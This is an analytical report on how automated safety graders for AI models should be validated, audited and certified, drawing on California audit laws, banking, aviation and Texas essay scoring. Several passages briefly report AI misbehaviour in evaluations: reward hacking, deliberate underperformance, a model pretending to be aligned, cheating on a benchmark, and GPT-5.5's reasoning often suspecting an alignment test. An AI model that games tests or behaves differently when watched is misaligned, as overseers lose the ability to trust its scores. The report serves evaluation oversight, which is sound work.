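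However, its scope leaves out much of what release decisions depend on. The Network excludes safeguard tests, agent tests, uplift studies, tests that need specialist expertise, and propensity tests, which measure how likely a model is to behave in a certain way. The invented fraud test is a safeguard test, so the guide doesn't formally cover it, though the advice on judge models would still be useful. The Network also leaves out the interpretation of results and sets no limit on how many errors a grader can make before its score stops supporting a claim.

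The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice sets broader requirements. According to the Network, Appendix 3 of its safety and security chapter requires model evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. For a grader, internal validity would mean that the score reflects the responses rather than a fault in the scoring. External validity would mean that the score remains accurate for the kind of responses real users get. Reproducibility would mean that another team can obtain the same result. An auditor would need separate evidence for each.

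In its May 2026 playbook, OpenAI asks evaluators to check every assessment for reward hacking, refusals, leaked answers, broken tasks and deliberate underperformance. It lists unfair scoring as one fault that can break a task. But it doesn't ask evaluators to measure a judge model's error rates, and it leaves open how to assess claims about misalignment or propensity.

Anthropic published its own recommendations on 13 November 2026, according to Kumari. Ryan reports in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* that the company wants developers to prioritise defining what to measure before testing, validating AI graders against human judgment, and reporting uncertainty. Anthropic also recommends documenting the test configuration so that others can reproduce the results.

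Anthropic gives more detail in *What we look for in a wellbeing evaluation*, a separate guide for researchers who study how AI affects users' wellbeing. The company asks them to report how well the grader agrees with experts, read a sample of transcripts by hand and consider using a different model as the judge. It lists models grading themselves or related models as a common problem. It also suggests at least 100 distinct test items for complex conversations and 1,000 for single questions. Those figures refer to test size, not the number of human labels, and the guide sets no minimum for agreement between the grader and experts.

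### What an auditor needs to see

How much an auditor can check depends on access:

| Material | What the auditor can do with it |
|---|---|
| Published report | Check whether the conclusion follows from the score |
| Individual scores and scoring code | Recompute the headline result |
| Raw responses and judge logs | Relabel a sample and estimate both error rates |
| The grader, with its prompt and rubric | Run perturbation and blinding tests |
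| The tested model | Collect new responses and check whether the developer's were typical |

Outside reviewers have often received confidential documents. For its review of Anthropic's sabotage risk report on Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) saw five passages that the public version redacts. For METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), Anthropic supplied a nonpublic supplement that included an internal review and some monitoring results. Documents like these help reviewers judge the company's argument, but an auditor can't relabel responses without the responses themselves.

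Reasoning traces, records of a model's intermediate reasoning, can also change how an auditor interprets a score. OpenAI describes a test in which the evaluator Apollo told GPT-5.5 that high scores might lead to unlearning or block its deployment. The model still answered correctly, which suggested that it wasn't deliberately underperforming. But in 52 percent of those samples, its reasoning showed moderate or stronger signs that it suspected an alignment test, compared with none of the control samples. An auditor who saw only the scores would have missed this reason for caution. OpenAI has given METR and Apollo access to such traces since GPT-5.

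Government evaluators can get access to the models themselves. In *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*, Edwards (2026) reports that the NIST centre then called CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. Developers frequently supplied versions with fewer safeguards or none. An auditor checking a dangerous-capability grader may need the same versions, because a model that refuses the questions produces few answers to grade.

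Dangerous content makes it harder to give an auditor access. Experts have to read answers about biological weapons to relabel them. The rubric may be hazardous too, because if it gives a point for identifying a missing step in a procedure, it may have to state that step. One solution is to bring the auditor to the material. The CAISI agreements allow testing in classified settings, and the centre has worked with the nonprofit OpenMined on ways to evaluate systems while keeping data confidential. But fewer experts can then take part, and the auditor can publish less.

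### Whether to publish the grader

Publishing a grader lets outsiders find its mistakes. A reader of the fraud test's rubric might notice that it doesn't say how to score a response that gives a warning and then complies. RAND published the code for its grading study so that others could reproduce the results, and Anthropic asks wellbeing researchers to release enough information to make theirs reproducible. The Princeton researchers think an agent's safety can't be evaluated without transcripts. In τ-bench transcripts, they found that wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation, which the final scores alone would not have shown.

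The main argument against publication is that developers can train models on the published material, on purpose or by accident. The Network recommends keeping test questions or answers private to reduce this risk. In FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, Max Fenkell of the data company Scale AI says that models "overfit" to widely distributed tests, so Scale held back the data for a chemistry benchmark it built with CAISI (since renamed CAISSI).

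If a company uses the same judge and rubric to reward a model in training and to test it before release, the model can learn to get high scores from that judge even if nobody outside the company has seen it. An auditor should therefore ask whether the company used the grading components, or close copies of them, at any point in training.

In July 2026, NIST launched a programme that tests AI models on datasets hidden from their developers. According to MeriTalk's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program*, companies submit their models and NIST tests them using common metrics. The first tasks cover quantum science, genomics and public safety. Hiding the data keeps it out of training, but outsiders still need a way to check the scoring.

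A developer can usually publish the scoring code, the judge's prompt, the general rubric and the measured error rates, while withholding the test prompts, the reference answers and anything hazardous. If publishing the current rubric would make the test easy to game, the developer can wait until it has replaced that rubric, but the auditor needs the version that produced the score.

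## Who should validate the grader

An auditor needs the rubric, the stored responses and the judge model, and all of them usually belong to the developer. In practice, then, the developer often decides who checks its grader. Four things affect how well a validator can do the job:

- Knowledge: does it understand both the grader and the subject, such as fraud or virology?
- Access: can it see the responses and rerun the grader?
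- Incentive: what does it gain or lose by finding a fault?
- Capacity: does it have enough qualified people to finish before the release?

### Six possible validators

| Validator | Knowledge | Access | Incentive | Capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team that built the grader | Knows the rubric best, but may share its blind spots | Full | Wants its own work to hold up | Can start at once, but has other deadlines |
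| Separate unit inside the developer | Good if it employs subject experts | Full, if management allows | Has no stake in the grader, but works for the company that wants the release | Can check every new version |
| Supplier of the judge model | Knows the model, but not the rubric or the responses | Its own model only | Wants to keep a customer | Can test the model in general, but not every use of it |
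| Outside evaluator | Often strong in one field | Whatever the developer grants | Earns nothing from the release, but needs access to the next model | Small teams and short deadlines |
| Licensed private verifier | At least what the licence demands | Whatever the contract or the law provides | Wants repeat business | Depends on how many firms qualify |
| Government institute | Strong on security topics | By agreement, or by law where one exists | Takes no fee, but answers to politicians | Depends on its budget and on hiring |

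The team that built the grader has to validate it first, because nobody else can fix faults as quickly. But if the team never considered a response that gives a warning and then complies, they may not look for one when they validate. They also know what they meant by the rubric, so they may accept a score that another reader of the rubric would reject.

The supplier of the judge model can warn its customers about known weaknesses and upcoming changes. But it would need the developer's rubric and an unreleased model's responses to measure how many harmful fraud messages the judge misses, and few developers would give those to a rival. If the developer uses one of its own models as the judge, it is also the supplier, so having the supplier validate the judge adds no independence.

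### Independent validation inside a bank

Banks commonly have a separate internal unit validate their models. They use statistical models to decide whom to lend to and how much capital to hold, and the people who build a model often work for the part of the bank that profits from it. To address this problem, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, two of the main US bank supervisors, issued guidance in 2011 asking banks for "effective challenge", which means critical analysis by objective, informed people who can find a model's limits and get them fixed. In general, validators were not to have developed or used the model, or to have a stake in whether it proved valid.

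The supervisors thought effective challenge depended on incentives, competence and influence, and that a separate unit on the organisation chart wasn't enough. For an AI developer, that would mean a unit with staff whose pay doesn't depend on the launch date and who include people who know the subject, and with a head who can stop the company from using a score until someone has fixed the grader. The last condition is probably the hardest to meet, because companies tend to discover a faulty grader shortly before a release, when a delay is most disruptive.

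Under the 2011 guidance, model builders could also do some of the validation themselves, as long as an independent person reviewed it critically. A bank that bought a model from a vendor still had to validate its own use of it. Both rules carry over well to automated graders. Under the second, a developer that licenses a well-known judge model can't rely on the supplier's general test results.

In the invented fraud test, such a unit would have experts relabel a sample of the responses and report the judge's errors to someone other than the head of the chatbot product.

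The precedent has two limits. A bank eventually learns which borrowers defaulted, so it can compare a lending model's forecasts with what happened. AI developers get much less feedback, since someone tricked by a fake bank message will rarely know that a chatbot wrote it. Bank validators also work under government examiners, who can inspect both the models and the validation. Anthropic has compared its new arrangement with METR to the examiners that regulators station inside the largest banks, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). The comparison fits METR's access better than its authority, because METR is there by agreement with Anthropic and has no legal power to order changes.

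### How outside review works now

OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025. Both have large staffs whose job is to build safety tests, which most outside evaluators lack. In their published findings, the companies acknowledged that automated graders had made mistakes. Rivals have a strong incentive to catch grading errors that flatter a competitor, but less incentive to look for errors that make the competitor look bad. The exercise also covered models that were already public, so it couldn't inform the decision to release them.

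Anthropic currently gives outside evaluators different rights at each of three levels, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Evaluators at the lowest level do narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those at the middle level receive more information and can publish without approval, although Anthropic can redact some details and the evaluators can publicly object to the redactions. Those at the highest level have similar publication rights and also get access like an employee's. In October 2026, METR was the only organisation at that level.

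METR still cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. These exclusions should not stop it from relabelling responses to test prompts or rerunning a judge. The ban on customer data could matter if a test used real conversations, which might be the best evidence of whether a grader works on what users ask.

SecureBio, the biology evaluator that had four days with OpenAI's Astra, is at Anthropic's lowest level. It is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, after publishing a pilot review of the previous report. Anthropic has said it will consider giving SecureBio more access and wider publication rights afterwards. Until then, if SecureBio found that a biology grader produces false passes, it would need Anthropic's permission to tell anyone. Anthropic might well give it, but readers can't learn much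 from the absence of bad news when a developer can block it.

Infobae reports that Anthropic wants its outside evaluators to have expertise, financial and operational independence, sufficient access, and freedom to publish. Anthropic counts the ability to notice that an evaluation has failed as part of expertise, for example because the model is only pretending to be aligned. That is close to asking evaluators to check the grader. SecureBio's current terms do not meet the condition on freedom to publish.

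METR has shown that an outside reviewer can publish findings that a developer won't like. In May, METR (2026) concluded that the section on automating AI research in Anthropic's February risk report didn't adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how staff used its models. METR objected to the survey's sample size, its coarse questions and their framing, and thought the results provided little evidence about the overall level of risk.

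A second assessment followed in November. METR spent about 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed employees, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. It estimated that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. It also compared the public and private versions of the August risk report with other internal data and found that the public version understated the acceleration, which would have been hard to establish from that version alone.

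Both assessments concerned the pace of AI research, not the error rates of a grader, but they are still the best recent evidence of what access makes possible and of its drawbacks. The published assessment omits some of the findings that most informed METR's conclusions about risk because Anthropic redacted them, as METR acknowledges in a passage quoted by thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgment on points they could otherwise check.

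Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement included in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but wrote that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. He also described this work as separate from that of the embedded evaluators, who have their own terms.

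That defence is reasonable for data on how to train models faster, but it would be much weaker for a grader's error rates. A rival would gain almost nothing from learning that a grader misses 40 percent of harmful responses. An attacker might gain something from learning which kinds it misses, so a developer could have grounds to withhold the breakdown by category, but would have little reason to withhold the overall figure.

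Evaluators can at least tell readers how much they have to take on trust. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot assessment with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, opens by stating that, except where noted, no further redacted information was important to its conclusions. An audit of a grader could include a similar statement. In October METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, according to CNA. Interviews would help with graders because the final files may not show that a team tried four rubrics and kept the one with the best result.

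### The argument for an outside validator

Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote one of California's two new laws on AI auditing, argues that industry can't be left to "grade its own homework", as quoted in CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*. Spelled out for graders, the argument runs:

1. A developer gains when its model passes a safety test.
2. People who gain from a result tend to judge the evidence in its favour.
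3. Outside validators don't have that interest.
4. Outside validators can do the work.
5. Therefore, outsiders should validate the graders that decide releases.

The developer does gain early from a pass, because revenue starts with the release, while the harm from a false pass may come months later and fall mostly on other people. But a company also needs to know what its product does, and it is the first to be misinformed when its grader misses harmful responses. Anthropic lowered its own BrowseComp scores after improving its cheating detection, although nobody outside had forced it to. Interests also differ within a company, since a product manager with a launch target gains much more from a pass than a safety researcher does. So the first premise supports taking validation away from people whose targets depend on the launch, and a separate unit inside the company could achieve that.

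The second premise is plausible wherever grading leaves room for judgment. If a response describes a bank scam in some detail but leaves out the exact wording, someone who wants the model to pass can honestly find reasons to score it 1 instead of 2.

The third premise is weaker. Esther Duflo and three other economists published an experiment in 2013 on private auditors who measured industrial pollution in the Indian state of Gujarat. The plants chose and paid these outside auditors, who systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true emissions were typically higher. The researchers then assigned auditors to some plants at random, paid them from a central pool and had others recheck their readings. Those auditors reported more truthfully, and the plants reduced their pollution.

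The Gujarat experiment shows that an auditor can be outside the company and still have a strong interest in pleasing it. The experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't show which one mattered most, and an AI evaluator with a public reputation may behave better than the Gujarat auditors did.

An AI evaluator that takes no payment from developers can still depend on them for access. METR lives on donations and accepts no payment for its evaluations, KSL reports. But METR acknowledges on its website that AI companies have given it access and tokens (free use of their models), which it uses in evaluations, research and engineering. Rif Saurous, who works at METR, told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI companies so that those companies will keep working with them, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI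 kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. An evaluator that reports that a developer's grader is worthless may therefore not get access to the next one.

Letting the developer choose which audits to publish also distorts results, even when every validator is honest. Suppose a system's true rate of harmful responses is exactly at the limit, and each careful audit has an even chance of measuring it as below the limit. A developer that commissions three independent audits has an 87.5 percent chance of getting at least one pass (1 − 0.5³). If it publishes only that one, the public sees a clean result from a reputable firm. One remedy is to require developers to announce each audit before it starts and publish the result, whatever it is.

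The fourth premise, that outsiders can do the work, depends on access, expertise and time. Even a good evaluator can fail if its access is restricted. After a 2025 review for Anthropic, METR warned that its methods at the time would not be robust to a developer that tried to game the review. A developer could, for instance, supply only transcripts on which its grader did well, so the validator should draw the sample itself.

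Expertise is scarce partly because the work is hard for everyone. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a US nonprofit, says in *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) that outside assessment can reduce conflicts of interest and bring in a wider range of skills. But it also notes that it remains difficult to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to measure. Outside assessors face the same difficulty as developers and usually have less time.

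Time is easier to quantify. The audit in the earlier example required expert labels for 338 responses. If two experts label each response and each label takes three minutes, that is about 34 hours of work. A developer with 30 such tests would need about 1,000 hours, or a little over four weeks for six experts working full time. In four days, the same six could cover five or six of the tests.

Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs similarly argues in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that six people can't audit a frontier AI company, because they would spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents. He adds that large banks get whole teams of resident examiners. He's probably right about auditing everything Anthropic does, but validating the graders behind a few release thresholds is a much smaller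 job. Six people could manage it if they had the right subject experts and more than a few days.

The four premises leave out the fact that outside evaluators often bring their own tests and choose their own graders. METR, for example, uses language models to help flag suspicious runs. An evaluator that selects a judge model, writes its rubric and then vouches for its accuracy is checking its own work, just as the developer's team would be. If its judge shares blind spots with the developer's, the two organisations may seem to confirm each other's false passes.

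The argument therefore supports a different conclusion from its own. The person who measures a grader's errors should have had no part in building or choosing it, and should neither gain from the release nor depend on the developer's goodwill. Hiring an outside firm is one way to get closer to that, but who selects the firm may matter as much as whether it is outside the developer.

### California's rules on auditors

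California is the first US state to regulate who may audit AI systems, under two laws that Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 9 September 2026. AB 1405 creates a compulsory register of AI auditors, and SB 813 creates a voluntary, higher tier of "independent verification organizations", or verifiers.

Under AB 1405, only registered auditors may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" from 1 January 2029. To keep auditors independent, the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) bars them from having a financial, business or employment interest that would reasonably be expected to impair their objectivity, other than reasonable pay for the audit. They also can't take on an audit that would require them to evaluate their own work, or assign anyone who, in the previous 12 months, worked for the audited company with material responsibility for the subject of the audit. Nobody may seek or accept a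 job with that company while working on the audit.

An earlier version of the bill also barred auditors from taking a job with the audited company for 12 months after the audit. The final law dropped this ban, so an auditor who hopes to work for the company can write a favourable report and apply for a job there as soon as the audit ends.

The rule against evaluating one's own work is useful when applied to graders. A consultancy that builds a judge model's rubric for a developer can't later conduct a covered audit that requires it to evaluate that rubric. But the rule has less effect on an auditor that brings its own grader, because the auditor may use the grader to examine the developer's model without formally evaluating the grader.

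It is less clear whether a covered audit reaches a developer's grader. AB 1405 defines a covered audit as an assessment of the "internal controls, processes, or systems" that a company needs in order to comply with state law. An earlier California law, SB 53, already requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework. If a framework promises that no model will be released above a certain test score, the company needs that test to comply, and the grader is plausibly one of the systems an auditor should assess. But AB 1405 doesn't rule out a narrower reading, in which the auditor confirms that the company ran the promised test and stayed under the limit, without relabeling any responses.

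The law is more direct about the auditor's own methods. Each applicant must submit a standard operating procedure that describes the basis for any claims about the "accuracy, reliability, or validity of its protocols". A firm that advertises an accurate judge model would have to explain the basis for that claim, but it may redact trade secrets, and the law sets no minimum level of accuracy. Audit reports must also list the limits of the audit, including any gaps in access, and auditors must keep the evidence behind their results for ten years. If a grader later proves faulty, someone could recheck the labels. The report goes to the audited company, and the law doesn't require anyone to publish it.

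SB 813 requires more of firms that want the higher status. According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), applicants must disclose the benchmarks, technologies, metrics and methods they propose to use. The state's Government Operations Agency must consider whether they have enough technical expertise, manage conflicts of interest and remain free of the assessed company's control. Verifiers may accept market-rate payment from that company, but the payment may not depend on the result. They must also report each year on their methods and any relevant changes in their funding.

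The agency could use the application to ask how a verifier has validated its own judge models, which would bring graders within the system. The law allows this but doesn't require it. The ban on payment by result also only partly addresses client pressure, because a developer that can't pay more for a pass can still hire a different verifier next year.

No developer has to use a verifier. The office of Senator McNerney, the law's sponsor, calls the system voluntary and flexible. But developers have some reason to pay for an audit, because it can matter if someone later sues them.

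According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, an earlier draft would have created a state commission to write the standards, with one set for legal compliance and a more demanding set for advanced safety. Under the final law, the agency instead sets criteria for verifiers and draws on existing standards, but there isn't yet much of a standard for graders.

Newsom then brought the deadlines forward in the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), signed on 18 September. The agency must publish its criteria for verifiers by 1 May 2027 instead of the start of 2028. It must set up the auditor register by 1 December 2027, more than a year before the date in AB 1405. A law-firm summary on Mondaq gives both May and December as the register deadline, but the order clearly specifies December. The order doesn't mention the ban on unregistered audits, so that still begins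 in 2029.

The order also asked for recommendations on new laws, including whether verifiers should work inside the large developers and check their safety frameworks and risk assessments. Under that proposal, a verifier would decide which standards were adequate. In November, a panel of four experts went further, saying the state should set baseline standards for all AI companies and require independent testing during training, development and deployment, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). The panel also wants the state to license verifiers and revoke the licences of those that lack independence or skill, CalMatters reports.

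The panel's most relevant idea for graders is that California should consider having officials, instead of developers, choose which auditor does each evaluation. This would prevent developers from seeking out a lenient validator, and it resembles one of the changes in the Gujarat experiment. If developers still paid the fees directly, the financial tie would remain, though it would matter less once they couldn't choose whom they paid. None of the panel's recommendations was law in early December.

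### Government review and the shortage of verifiers

A government institute avoids some financial conflicts of interest because it doesn't need the developer as a client. It can also work in classified settings with material too dangerous for most private firms. A single institute could compare graders across companies by having each developer's grader score the same confidential set of harmful responses with expert labels. Validators then wouldn't each have to find their own rare examples, but the institute would still need fresh labels for responses from each new system.

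But a government institute isn't automatically as independent as a grader's validator should be. Without a law that gives it access, it relies on developers to cooperate, much as METR does. Its priorities can also change with the government. KSL notes that the Trump administration has encouraged AI companies to police themselves, so a federal institute may find it hard to overrule a company's test result. And if an institute writes its own rubrics and picks its own judge models, as the AI Security Institute has done, someone else should validate those.

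Licensing private firms could add capacity, but few may qualify. NPR's estimate of a few dozen outside evaluators worldwide includes organisations that cover only one subject, and a biology evaluator can't validate a grader for fraud or cyberattacks. The people who know most about a developer's graders have often just left that developer, and AB 1405 bars them from auditing their own past work for a year. Verifiers also need strong computer security, because they can lose their status under SB 813 for lapses. As long as audits are voluntary, a new firm has little assurance of enough customers to cover these costs.

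Accounting firms could fill part of the gap. Under AB 1405, licensed accountants who follow their profession's rules automatically meet the independence and competence standards. They also have long experience sampling records and documenting evidence. Most firms would have to hire statisticians to estimate a judge's error rates, and virologists or fraud investigators to label the responses.

If the state made testing compulsory before enough firms were ready to do it, releases would wait in a queue or the agency would have to lower its standards. In a small market, each developer also sees the same one or two verifiers every year, and familiarity can make a verifier less critical. These are good reasons to phase in a requirement, but weaker reasons to leave validation with the team that built the grader, since a separate unit inside the company can start immediately.

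Because outsiders are scarce, they could review the developer's labels instead of producing a full set themselves, in line with the banking guidance. Suppose the developer's internal unit collects the 338 labels, and an assigned outsider draws 30 at random and has its own experts relabel them blind. If 10 percent of the developer's labels are wrong, the outsider has about a 96 percent chance of finding at least one mistake while relabelling less than a tenth of the set. If only 1 percent are wrong, the chance falls to about 26 percent. Those three or four wrong labels can still decide a result near the threshold, so when a result is that close, the outsider should recheck every label that could change the verdict.

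## What certifying a grader would mean

Having experts recheck labels before every release takes time that few organisations have. Certification offers a way to share the work, because someone tests the grader once and others rely on the result until it expires. There are four different things that an official body could approve:

- The grader: this judge model, with this rubric and prompt, makes no more than a stated share of errors on a stated kind of response.
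- The evaluation method: a procedure, such as blind relabelling followed by a correction for the judge's errors, gives sound results when people follow it.
- The laboratory: an organisation has the staff and procedures to run such tests competently. This kind of approval is accreditation.
- The auditor: a firm may sell audits, as under California's new licensing rules.

An accredited laboratory can still pick a bad grader, and a careless team can run an approved grader on the wrong version of a chatbot. Feng and colleagues use "certification" to mean their statistical test of whether a model's failure rate is below a limit, which would certify the chatbot rather than the grader.

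No scheme seems to certify graders themselves as of early December 2026, but the evidence is thin. Failure-First, a small project that publishes reports written by AI agents, says that no jurisdiction certifies or accredits automated evaluators, citing its own legal memo. Official guidance is at least consistent with that. The announcement of NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), the August draft on designing assessments, doesn't mention certifying graders. The Box Commons complains that NIST's earlier draft on automated benchmarks covers neither the use of results for certification nor how often to repeat an evaluation. A scheme in a single industry could still exist without having drawn much attention.

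### A specimen certificate

The certificate below is invented. It covers a judge model for the fraud test.

| Entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Grader | One dated version of the judge model, with fixed settings, prompt and rubric |
| Use | Deciding whether a single response gives usable help with fraud |
| Domain and language | Bank impersonation, fake invoices and fraud against relatives; English only |
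| Systems it may grade | Text chatbots of the kinds tested, with safeguards on; no agents |
| Maximum miss rate | 10 percent with 95 percent confidence (at most 12 misses in 200 harmful responses) |
| Maximum false-alarm rate | 0.5 percent with 95 percent confidence (at most 4 flags in 2,000 harmless responses) |
| Tests passed | Blind relabelling, repeated runs, added and removed warnings, planted faults |
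| Conflicts of interest | Whether the judge's maker also makes any system it may grade |
| Expiry | Six months after issue |
| Void if | The judge, settings, prompt or rubric changes; a developer trains the tested system on the judge's scores; or a later check finds errors above either limit |

A grader with a true miss rate of 10 percent on harmful responses would have about a 3 percent chance of missing 12 or fewer out of 200. One with a true miss rate of 5 percent would have about an 80 percent chance of passing. These figures are for all three types of fraud together. Setting a separate limit for each type would require about 200 harmful examples per type, and adding Hindi would require a new set in Hindi, so a broad certificate costs much more than a narrow one.

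The developer also has to adjust its release limit for the grader's errors, as in Feng and colleagues' procedure. If the grader may miss a tenth of harmful responses, a limit of 2 percent becomes 1.8 percent, before any safety margin.

The certificate restricts which systems the grader may score because, as Fiedler found, a grader's error rates can differ between systems. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) makes the same point about agents. Its protocol corrects a score only where the labelled examples cover the agent being scored, and otherwise gives a range of possible results.

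For the planted faults, the certifier could borrow the design of *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026). Like RAND's Judge Reliability Harness, the study inserts faults into records of an agent's work, in this case on clinical tasks. It counts misses separately for the faults that could do the most harm. It also tests whether judges that see only the final answer can detect faults that leave that answer unchanged.

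Reliability statistics borrowed from educational testing would be a poor substitute for these tests. One of them, Cronbach's alpha, measures how consistently the items on a test agree with one another. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) warns that alpha can rise when a judge's errors cluster together, so the judge with the higher alpha may be less accurate. To learn about the judge itself, a certifier needs correct labels or several wordings of the judge's instructions.

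Some of the entries resemble those on a disclosure card that Failure-First designed for graders, which covers the version, maker, known limitations, conflicts of interest and update policy. The card Failure-First filled in for its own judge is a good argument for having someone else check, because it lists the judge's maker as producing none of the tested models in one field and one of them in the next.

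### Aviation: qualifying a tool when nobody repeats its check

Engineers use software tools to check the software that flies aircraft, and a faulty tool can miss errors in it. The standard DO-178C covers airborne software, and DO-330 covers the tools. "Qualifying" a tool means showing that the authorities can accept its output on a particular project. The FAA's *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017) accepts these standards as one way, but not the only way, to comply with US airworthiness rules.

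According to the Forum for Aeronautical Software's *Tool Qualification Impacts* (2020), a tool that eliminates, reduces or automates a required process needs qualification unless someone independently verifies its output. Most compilers, which turn source code into a program that can run, are exempt because engineers test the program afterwards.

Pothon (2015), in *Dissimilar tools*, gives the three criteria that DO-178C uses to sort the remaining tools:

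- Criterion 1: the tool's output becomes part of the airborne software, so the tool could insert an error.
- Criterion 2: the tool automates a check and could miss an error, and the team also uses its result to justify dropping or reducing some other process.
- Criterion 3: the tool could miss an error, but the team relies on it only for the check it performs.

The criterion and the importance of the airborne software determine the tool qualification level, or TQL. Level A software could contribute to a catastrophic failure, and level D software only to a minor one.

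| Software level | Criterion 1 | Criterion 2 | Criterion 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | TQL-1 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 |
| B | TQL-2 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 |
| C | TQL-3 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
| D | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

TQL-1 has 76 objectives and TQL-5 has 14. Most tools are at TQL-5, where the applicant treats the tool as a black box and doesn't have to provide evidence of how it was built. TQL-4 also requires a full description of the tool's functions and some detail about its architecture (Pothon, 2013, *DO-330/ED-215 Benefits of the New Tool Qualification Document*). The supplier of a commercial judge model might be unwilling to provide that information.

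These criteria transfer well to graders. If experts read every response anyway, the grader needs no qualification. If its verdicts replace their reading, criterion 3 applies. If the developer also cancels a round of attacks by human testers because the automated score was good, criterion 2 applies. A developer that uses the grader's scores as rewards in training comes close to meeting criterion 1, because the grader's mistakes influence the product.

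In aviation, the tool's user also bears most of the responsibility. *A Concept for a Qualifiable (Meta)-Modeling Framework Deployable in Systems and Tools* (2021) notes that a tool is qualified only for a specific application and that the user is fully responsible for the qualification, though the supplier can help with a kit of documents and test reports. The user also tests the tool in the environment where it will run. For a grader, that would mean testing it with the developer's own rubric and prompt, on the system being evaluated.

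Using two tools doesn't automatically remove the need to qualify them. Pothon counts two tools as "dissimilar" only if they share no code libraries and their makers have taken steps to prevent shared errors, such as using separate development teams or different technical methods. These conditions are his own view, since aviation specialists couldn't agree on this topic. Two judge models trained on much the same text would have trouble meeting these conditions.

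A tool can also lose its qualified status. According to the summary of the rules in *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026), a team may reuse a tool without requalifying it only if the version, requirements, operating environment, supporting evidence and qualification level are all the same. The applicant has to prove that nothing relevant has changed. If the tool changes, an impact analysis determines which evidence the team has to renew.

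The comparison with aviation breaks down over what counts as a correct output. A tool that checks code against a coding standard has written rules to follow, so testers can usually work out the right answer for each test, but nobody has an equally complete definition of a harmful response. Black-box testing is also weaker evidence for a judge model, because a small change in wording can alter its verdict. Finally, DO-178C requires several layers of checking, so an error that one tool misses may still be caught later, whereas an AI release rule may depend on a single score.

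### Education: essay scoring in Texas

Texas has used software to score most written answers in its state school tests, known as STAAR, since December 2023. Texas Education Agency's *Texas STAAR RLA Spring 2024 Administration* covers 9.7 million answers in reading and language arts, of which the scoring engine alone scored about 72 percent. The engine uses measures of writing quality and meaning, and learns from answers that people have scored. The agency's contractor compares it with human scorers in three ways:

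- Exact agreement with the final human score may be at most 5.25 percentage points lower than agreement between two people.
- Quadratic weighted kappa, a version of kappa that penalises large disagreements much more than small ones, may be at most 0.10 lower than between two people.
- The standardised mean difference, which is the gap between the average scores divided by their standard deviation, may be at most 0.15 in either direction.

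The agency has no comparable human figure for an essay's total score, which is the sum of two readers' scores, so it requires a weighted kappa of at least 0.7 instead. The mean difference is also useful because an engine that scores everyone slightly too high can still have a high kappa. All the questions met the standards in spring 2024.

In Texas, people score more than a quarter of the answers without seeing the engine's scores, and their scores replace the engine's. The state sends them about 10 percent of all answers at random, plus unusual answers and those the engine scored with low confidence. During the test period, the contractor refits the engine to new human scores from that year's students, then rescores every answer. This is a much stronger safeguard than a certificate based on last year's essays.

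Texas schools can ask for a human to rescore a STAAR test. They made 64,489 such requests for reading tests in spring 2026, compared with 21,620 a year earlier and 2,758 in 2024, according to KSAT's *STAAR rescoring requests triple after more Texas schools question computer grading* (2026). Rescoring raised more than 13,300 scores. Computers had done the original scoring in 58 percent of those cases, and people had done it in the rest.

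These figures don't show that the engine is less accurate than people. If it had first scored about 72 percent of the tests that schools sent back, its scores would have gone up less often than the human ones. But schools chose which tests to send back, and human scorers are given more of the difficult answers, so the comparison isn't a fair test of either.

Nobody can use the figures to estimate the overall error rate either. A school pays $50 for each test whose score doesn't change, so it has a reason to send only tests whose scores are likely to change. News-Journal's *Dallas ISD asked for rescore of thousands of STAAR tests* reports that the state doesn't allow rescoring to lower a score. Schools therefore look for scores that are too low, and nobody appeals scores that are too high. An appeals process for AI releases would have the same flaw if only developers could appeal, because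 they would contest false alarms but not false passes.

Since December 2025, the Texas Education Agency has also automatically rescored essays when a student is one point from the next performance level, although state law doesn't require this until the 2027–28 school year. This directs human effort to cases where a single mistake can change the outcome. In Dallas, automatic and requested rescores together helped five schools improve their official ratings, KSAT reports. An AI developer could copy the idea, but for safety it should recheck systems that narrowly pass.

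Banning the engine wouldn't end scoring errors. Texas Public Radio (2026) reports that a separate review raised the ratings of nine schools and five districts, and the engine had scored none of the answers involved. The agency also says that scoring all essays by hand would cost an extra $15 million to $20 million a year.

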